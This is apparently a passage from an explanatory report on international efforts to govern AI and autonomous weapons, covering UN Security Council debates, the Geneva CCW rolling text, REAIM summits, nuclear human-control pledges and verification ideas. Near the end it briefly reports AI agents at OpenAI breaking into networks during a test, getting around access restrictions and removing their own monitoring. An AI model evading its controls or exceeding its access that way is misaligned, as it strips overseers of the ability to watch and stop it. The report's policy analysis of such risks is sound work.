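A company that warns its product could endanger humanity also signals to customers and investors how powerful the product is. Strict rules can also help a large developer, which can afford lawyers, tests and insurance more easily than a new competitor. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspected "a marketing stunt" and said the distrust was understandable, but he replied that the agents' behaviour was "well documented and validated by many independent experts".

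That answers the charge that the companies made the danger up. Three outside researchers confirmed what happened in July, although they worked under limits agreed with OpenAI, and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. It does not answer the charge that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. To address that, Bengio asked for "true scientific independence" from the companies and wanted them to carry the burden of proof. Licensing would still favour firms that can afford to apply.

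The opposing proposals also have commercial interests behind them. Hugging Face hosts open models and would benefit if governments promoted them. Delangue's warning to the Council against science-fiction imagery and describing AI as if it were human is fair advice about language. But the case for stricter control of agents rests on their recorded actions and does not require believing that they have feelings or hate anybody.

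### Britain, France and China

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies were right to say "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Miliband promised to put control of AI at the centre of its discussions and to seek a single set of global safety standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation that would keep the benefits of AI while avoiding the worst outcomes.

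China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke less about runaway AI than about American power. Fu said countries should be free to choose their technology and should resist a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and powers seeking "digital hegemony". Fu also recommended open-source models, which are China's main route into foreign markets. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This position is more useful to Britain and France than the American one, though agreeing to oversight in principle is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

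Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, urged the Council not to let "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe. Smaller states have little influence over what the leading developers do. According to Ressa, the United States alone has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, so a treaty that every other country signed would not cover most of it.

### The American case against global governance

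Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted that people worry about control of AI, but said the worry was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He considered international dialogue acceptable as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". The United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of its technology.

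The American speech of 2025 had given more of the reasoning. It argued that the spread of AI will make countries more productive, give individuals more power and speed up science. It said broad regulation slows this down and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The speech also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. On the eve of the 2026 meeting, Trump also cited rivalry with China, saying that the United States would reject efforts to control AI as it tries to win the race (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

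The fear of centralisation is a serious objection only to an international body with the power to decide who may build advanced AI. Any government would gain a great deal by capturing such a body, and Bengio, Altman and Amodei also worry about concentrated power. Common tests, a shared definition of an incident and a duty to warn other countries would give no international official control over development. The American government was negotiating a warning system with China that week, so it evidently thought some rules between governments were compatible with winning the race.

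The tone of the American position softened a little during the autumn. By 19 November, Trump was telling foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in "Trump warns against robust regulations".

### Escaping control and delegating a killing

The briefing took place in a week when leaders were also talking about weapons, and they often mixed the two subjects. The day before the briefing, Guterres had warned of "killer robots". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin "to decide what happens on the battlefield". Borenstein and Peltz wrote that the question for most leaders was whether people or machines should control life-and-death decisions.

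Bengio, Altman and Amodei feared systems that act against their developers' wishes. Guterres and Zelenskyy had a different concern, which was weapons that choose whom to kill because their owners want them to. The Russian drone that apparently picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia fits Guterres and Zelenskyy's concern, because its operators seem to have given up the decision on purpose.

The difference affects what governments should do. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which were taking a test. The drone ran on a small onboard computer, so a licence for frontier models would not have covered it. A diplomat who calls for "human control of AI" can win approval from people with either fear without committing to a remedy for either.

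The debates on autonomous weapons and advanced AI also share vocabulary. In Xinhua's account, Altman asked for advanced AI to stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had introduced for individual attacks with weapons. Nobody has worked out what such control would require for tens of thousands of agents running at once. Negotiators at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have spent years on what the phrase means for weapons and cannot be expected to settle what it means for agents.

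### Agreements outside the Council

While the Council was meeting, China's president, Xi Jinping, was travelling to Washington for a state visit. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the two countries were discussing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By early October the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, was calling the outcome "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

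Even a narrow deal could be valuable. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, Beijing could reasonably suspect an attack by the American government. An early warning would give it another explanation to check. A trusted channel is also one of the few remedies for the confusion between accidents and attacks in Payne's war games. But a government can't warn others about an incident until it knows about it, and warnings will be slow if companies take as long to report incidents as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. Companies therefore also need a duty to tell their own government quickly.

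France took a different route, working with companies and friendly states. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). The text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

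The alerts match what all four speakers asked the Council for in September and may be the most useful part of the Paris Call. The promise on testing is weaker because each company can decide when testing is appropriate. Google's absence matters because it develops some of the most capable models, and signatories cannot share alerts about those models if they do not receive them.

The Council returned to AI in late November. Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect victims of war, also made a statement. The organisation has long wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed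 to attack people. Only the first prohibition comes close to the argument from loss of control, because the second would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

A year is very short for a global agreement, especially one that the United States opposes. Britain may offer a more practical forum in the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. No G20 member has a formal veto, but the group works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). A principle that broad might win agreement because it does not specify who must be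 able to stop which system, or how fast.

### What the Council can do despite the veto

By the end of November 2026, the Council had debated AI repeatedly and issued statements, but had made no binding rule about it. *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from the Center on International Cooperation, says a dedicated Council body or agenda item would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists. It recommends that the Council instead use existing tools, such as holding regular briefings on AI, including AI in its work on particular countries, and asking the experts who already monitor sanctions to look for violations that involve AI.

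These steps would help with one of the gaps the paper identifies, the Council's lack of regular access to technical expertise. The scientific panel could supply that expertise. Regular briefings would also be hard to block, since a permanent member cannot use its veto to stop a meeting.

Before taking stronger action, the Council must determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace. It can then order sanctions or authorise force, and states must comply with its binding decisions. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the threat need not come from a hostile government. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could in principle say the same of an AI system that was spreading through other countries' networks. Such a resolution would need nine votes and no veto from a permanent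 member. The system would most likely come from an American or Chinese company, and the United States and China both hold vetoes, so the company's own government could block the resolution.

The Council has also set general rules before. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That duty already covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, so part of Amodei's narrowest proposal is formally in force. A similar resolution could require states to make AI companies report dangerous incidents. The permanent members agreed in 2004 because none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons, but they have less reason to agree on frontier AI, which two of them see as a source of national power.

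Even without resolutions, debates may slowly affect the law. Customary international law develops when states behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires it. *Aware but Unwired* argues that repeating terms such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the General Assembly contributes to this process and makes some positions harder to defend. The effect is probably real but weak, because states have so far used the phrase for both missiles and chatbots, and it is hard to show that they believe the law requires something when they don't agree on what it requires. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can also avoid being bound by it, and the United States has formally recorded its objections two years in a row.

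## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

States agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people must keep some control over them, but no binding text specifies how much control or what kind. The main talks take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to which states can add protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. It has five so far, and the latest, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after wars, as Magnus Løvold notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

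### Why one country can stop the talks

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so any rule that passes has the consent of the states most likely to use such weapons. Many governments prefer this forum for that reason, even though it is slow. South Africa and South Korea warned in September 2026 against splitting the subject among several forums, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

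The talks began in 2014, and in 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any of them can attend. Delegations have proposed everything from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the group draft what a treaty might contain while members still disagreed about whether to have one.

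The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the "rolling text" and revised it through 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covers a system if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or if people use it only to destroy objects.

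The draft bans some of these weapons and regulates the others. It prohibits any that are indiscriminate by nature or otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The second ban depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself. A drone that homes in on radars might be lawful over open sea, where only warships carry radar, and unlawful near a civilian airport.

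For weapons that pass these tests, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase joins the two words that campaigners and the Pentagon had argued over since 2012, and "context-appropriate" is closer to the American "appropriate" than to Article 36's "meaningful". But the draft also lists measures that give the phrase some content. States should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
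- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Other provisions call for realistic testing, training, understandable controls and steps against automation bias. The draft does not say that a person must approve each attack. Someone could set a narrow task, area and time limit, then let the weapon operate without further approval, and still comply with the draft, much like the commander with the automatic gun at the port.

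The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepted a July 2026 version of the text as a basis for negotiations, but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because of the significant risk that using them would violate the law that protects civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may be lawful targets only temporarily. For example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be carrying them when the weapon strikes. The ICRC warned that without such additions, the text would largely restate existing law.

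### What the last night removed

The group's final session officially ended on Friday 4 September, but the chair "stopped the clock" that evening so that delegates could continue, and they finished in the early hours of Saturday. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists most of the deletions that IANS reports. A week later, France's delegate mentioned one more while naming elements missing from the adopted report.

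| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement still required, to comply with the law |
| Targets identified by AI | People review them before an attack | Removed |
| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable operation | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | People must take them into account | Removed |
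| Design and development | Covered | Removed |
| System changing its own mission parameters | Not significantly without human intervention | Missing |

Many of the deleted provisions would help an overseer. A commander cannot sensibly limit where and for how long a weapon operates without knowing how predictable it is. Without traceability, investigators may be unable to tell whether a wrong attack came from a bad order, a faulty sensor or something the system had learned.

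Even the surviving requirement is ambiguous, which allows parties that read it differently to accept it. In speeches around the adoption, the American and Turkish delegates called it "control and human judgment", a word order in which the control need not be human. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise it directly or indirectly. Turkey also said, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, counts the affirmation of human control among the report's positive elements.

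The definition of an autonomous weapon is a more solid achievement, after more than a decade without one. It covers any system that "is capable of" acting alone, whatever its designers intended. The chair explained that, under the report, people who pick out one particular formation of vehicles have chosen a specific group of targets. If they instead give the weapon a category, such as "tanks", and it selects which objects to attack, it falls within the definition. On this reading, the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would be an autonomous weapon if the Ukrainian experts are right that it was looking for a type of object when it reached the petrol station.

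Austria said the result was "quite below our expectations" but still wanted to use it as a basis for negotiations. In den Bosch called it "monumental". Both judgements are reasonable. For the first time, 128 states had agreed on what they were discussing, but they reached that agreement by removing much of what they might have promised.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide about a treaty. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a protocol by 2028.

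Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, in a dispute over the rights of observers that Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording then changed. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". During Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. The head of the Russian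 delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The conference agreed on Saturday 21 November that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the states will decide only after the drafting ends whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any member can then object to a protocol, as Russia did this time.

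The Geneva mandate doesn't name a convention as its goal or allow a vote if consensus fails, and this gives opponents much more power than the disputed change of verb does. The General Assembly's committee on cybercrime had a mandate that named a convention as its goal, and its members could vote if they failed to reach consensus. The Assembly set up that committee in 2019 to "elaborate" the convention, in a resolution that Russia itself sponsored, and adopted the finished treaty five years later.

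Russia's main reason for opposing new restrictions is that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Its delegate said in September that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own "forms and methods" of human control. The United States also relies on existing law, and prefers voluntary guidelines. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the US position had hardened over the previous six months and that Russia, India and Turkey supported it. American delegates said the experts needed more time to work out how the law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review.

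Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody wrote the existing rules for machines that choose their own targets. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The talks suggest this is the stronger argument, because governments that all accept the law of war could not agree whether it requires a weapon to be predictable. The American point about unfinished technical work also has some merit, because a ban that nobody can apply to a modified system would not restrain much. But the American delegation helped to delete the requirements on which that work had made the most progress.

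The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the outcome as the most that consensus allowed. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now seek one elsewhere. Governments that found the CCW too slow have done this before, writing separate treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

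### What 163 votes mean

The UN General Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament and includes every member state. On 29 October 2026 it approved a resolution asking the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument" on autonomous weapons, as Løvold reported. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

The wording of the Assembly's resolutions on these weapons has become firmer each year. In the first, in December 2023, the Assembly mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In 2025 it told the CCW to finish its set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as reported by Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one.

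The resolution that 163 states voted for refers to "an instrument", which could be voluntary, so those states do not necessarily want a binding treaty. In early September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the CCW's membership. During the November conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These numbers are large, but the missing governments include those with the most advanced programmes. Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding, so a large vote can make it politically harder for states to refuse, but they still have the right to do so.

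The UN General Assembly has a separate process for military AI other than autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea affirming that international law applies to AI at every stage of its military use and asking governments for their views on its opportunities and risks. Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later the Assembly added informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. This is the UN process that could cover decision-support systems such as Maven, but so far it has produced only exchanges of opinion and no rules.

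### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and produce voluntary statements. The number of signatories has fallen as the texts have become more specific, the opposite of the trend in the New York votes.

About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The organisers had not invited Russia. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul. The third summit took place in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, Reuters reported. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while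 the United States and China declined.

The La Coruña principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They also call for states to share information about national oversight where security allows. A state could follow all of this without much sacrifice, so military disadvantage alone does not easily explain the refusals. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly. By then, the American government also opposed international AI rules more generally.

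At the first summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It deserves more attention because it covers all military AI and comes close to naming loss of control as a problem. It says states should be able to detect unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows "unintended behavior". Like the REAIM texts, it has no inspectors or penalties.

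### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

The leading powers have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said jointly in 2022 that they would maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the United States and China had done so together.

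The 2022 wording is broader because it covers the actions that *inform* a decision, including early warning and the advice a president receives. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader who freely chose to launch because software had falsely reported an attack would have complied with it.

Neither statement specifies which person must be in control, or when. Britain's prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An officer may open the letter years after the prime minister made that decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Russia is believed to have kept, to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead. By most accounts, sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions, and a small crew in a bunker would then send the launch orders. People take part in both arrangements,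 but a crew that has lost contact with everyone and trusts its sensors has little to check them against. A promise of "human control" covers that crew as well as a president who has good advice and an hour to decide.

The pledges are political statements, with no agreed definition and no means of checking them. In 2023 the United States included the nuclear commitment in the first published version of its Political Declaration, then dropped it from the final text. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution that asked for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. The vote suggests that nuclear powers want to define their pledges themselves, although a government can oppose such a resolution and still keep its own pledge.

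The pledges are still worth having because they give officials a reason to refuse a proposal to automate launch. States give up little by making them, since no leader wants to hand this decision to a machine. The pledges are therefore weak evidence that states would accept limits on weapons they want to use every day.

### Would restraint survive a rival's cheating?

At La Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would be safer if all limited military AI, but none wants to be the only one that does. Whether they face such a dilemma depends on how dangerous military AI is to the government using it.

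Suppose two rival armies currently require human approval for each attack. If one drops the requirement while the other keeps it, the first gains 2 points from its greater speed and the second loses 5. Dropping the requirement also leads to accidents, and each army has to estimate how many points it would lose from its own accidents.

| Expected cost of accidents | Best choice if the rival keeps approval | Best choice if the rival drops it |
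|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop it | Drop it |
| 3 | Keep it | Drop it |
| 6 | Keep it | Keep it |

With a cost of 1, the armies are in the dilemma that Brekelmans described, and a treaty would need strong enforcement. With a cost of 6, each would keep human approval even without a treaty. The middle case is the most interesting for diplomats because each army prefers restraint as long as the other shows it, but suspicion alone can end that restraint. Evidence about loss of control therefore affects arms control. If commanders become convinced that their own systems may do things nobody intended, restraint seems less like a concession to the enemy, though in war they may still decide that losing is worse than any accident.

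The military disadvantage of restraint also depends on the rule. Approving every target requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and jamming is a major reason armies in Ukraine have turned to machine vision. Limits on a weapon's area and operating time need no link, and they also protect the army's own troops and aircraft. In a war, armies would probably keep following these limits longer than a rule that requires approval of every target.

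Suspicion is hard to remove because software is hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't. Governments would be unlikely to show their targeting code to a rival, who could use it to find ways of fooling the weapon. Even a thorough inspection would prove only what software the drone contained that day, because an update can change it in minutes.

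In 2013, the arms-control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial answer in which armies would keep a sealed record of each attack, with the video, the sensor data and the operator's commands. A computer would reduce the record to a short code, known as a hash, which would come out different if anyone altered the record. The army would deposit only the code with an international body. If somebody later disputed an attack, the army could release the full record, and inspectors would check that it produced the same code. The method protects secrets and makes later forgery very difficult. It cannot prove that the original record was genuine or that the army made one for every attack, and it would not show whether the operator understood what they were doing.

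In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth recommend that when states cannot verify a weapon's software, they consider regulating features visible from outside, such as its size, range or payload. A ban on very small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on autonomy, but it would also cover some drones that people pilot and exclude large autonomous weapons.

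Past weapons treaties offer some support for both sides. In 1995 the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely, and the ban has largely held without inspections. But such lasers were not very useful, whereas autonomy helps with almost every military task. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which also had no inspections, but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The 1997 landmine treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, although the largest powers stayed out. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

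States can therefore accept limits that their rivals have not, but they are more likely to keep the promise when the weapon is of limited use or the rival seems far away. A state could compromise by making its promise conditional. Many countries that signed the 1925 protocol against chemical weapons reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used them first. A similar condition for autonomous weapons would be harder to apply, because an army might not be able to prove that an enemy's drone had acted without human control.

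### How far the texts reach frontier AI

The Geneva texts deal with weapons that choose their own targets. Most of these weapons run fairly narrow software on small computers, and the danger is that they will misread a scene. Limits on area, time and targets work well against that danger, whether the mistake comes from a bad sensor or a badly chosen goal.

Frontier models mostly fall outside these texts. Like Lavender, a model that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under the definition agreed in September. A requirement for people to review targets identified by AI came closest to covering such models, but it was deleted from the report. An agent that breaks into military networks is a harder case, because governments have not settled when software counts as a weapon. The draft's practical limits would also be hard to apply to such an agent. A drone can be kept within a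 defined area, but an agent would have to be confined to certain accounts and connections, and the agents at OpenAI found ways around such restrictions.

The drafts were written for machines that may fail but do not work against their controls, as a misaligned system might. The December version required that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time. Engineers can test whether the switch works, but it is harder to show that a capable agent will leave the switch alone, and OpenAI has reported agents that removed their own monitoring during routine work. The adopted report lacks the provision most relevant to this problem, which covered systems that change their own mission parameters. The negotiators also removed design and development from the text, although misalignment arises at that stage.

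There are fair reasons to keep loss of control over advanced AI out of the talks on autonomous weapons. No government is known to have put a frontier agent in sole charge of a lethal weapon, and a treaty restricting drones would never be finished if alignment had to be solved first. But the broader discussions of military AI are not filling the gap either. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two sets of talks. Since then, the Geneva group has received a mandate limited to autonomous weapons, while the broader texts on military AI remain voluntary and have lost American support.

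Verification might be easier for the most advanced models than for drones. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that these chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check what a developer had trained and how. Such inspections could support an agreement on how powerful a model states may build, or which tests it must pass. They would not show what an army did with the finished model, because anybody can copy it to other machines. No state has yet proposed such inspections in the Geneva talks, whose mandate would not cover them.
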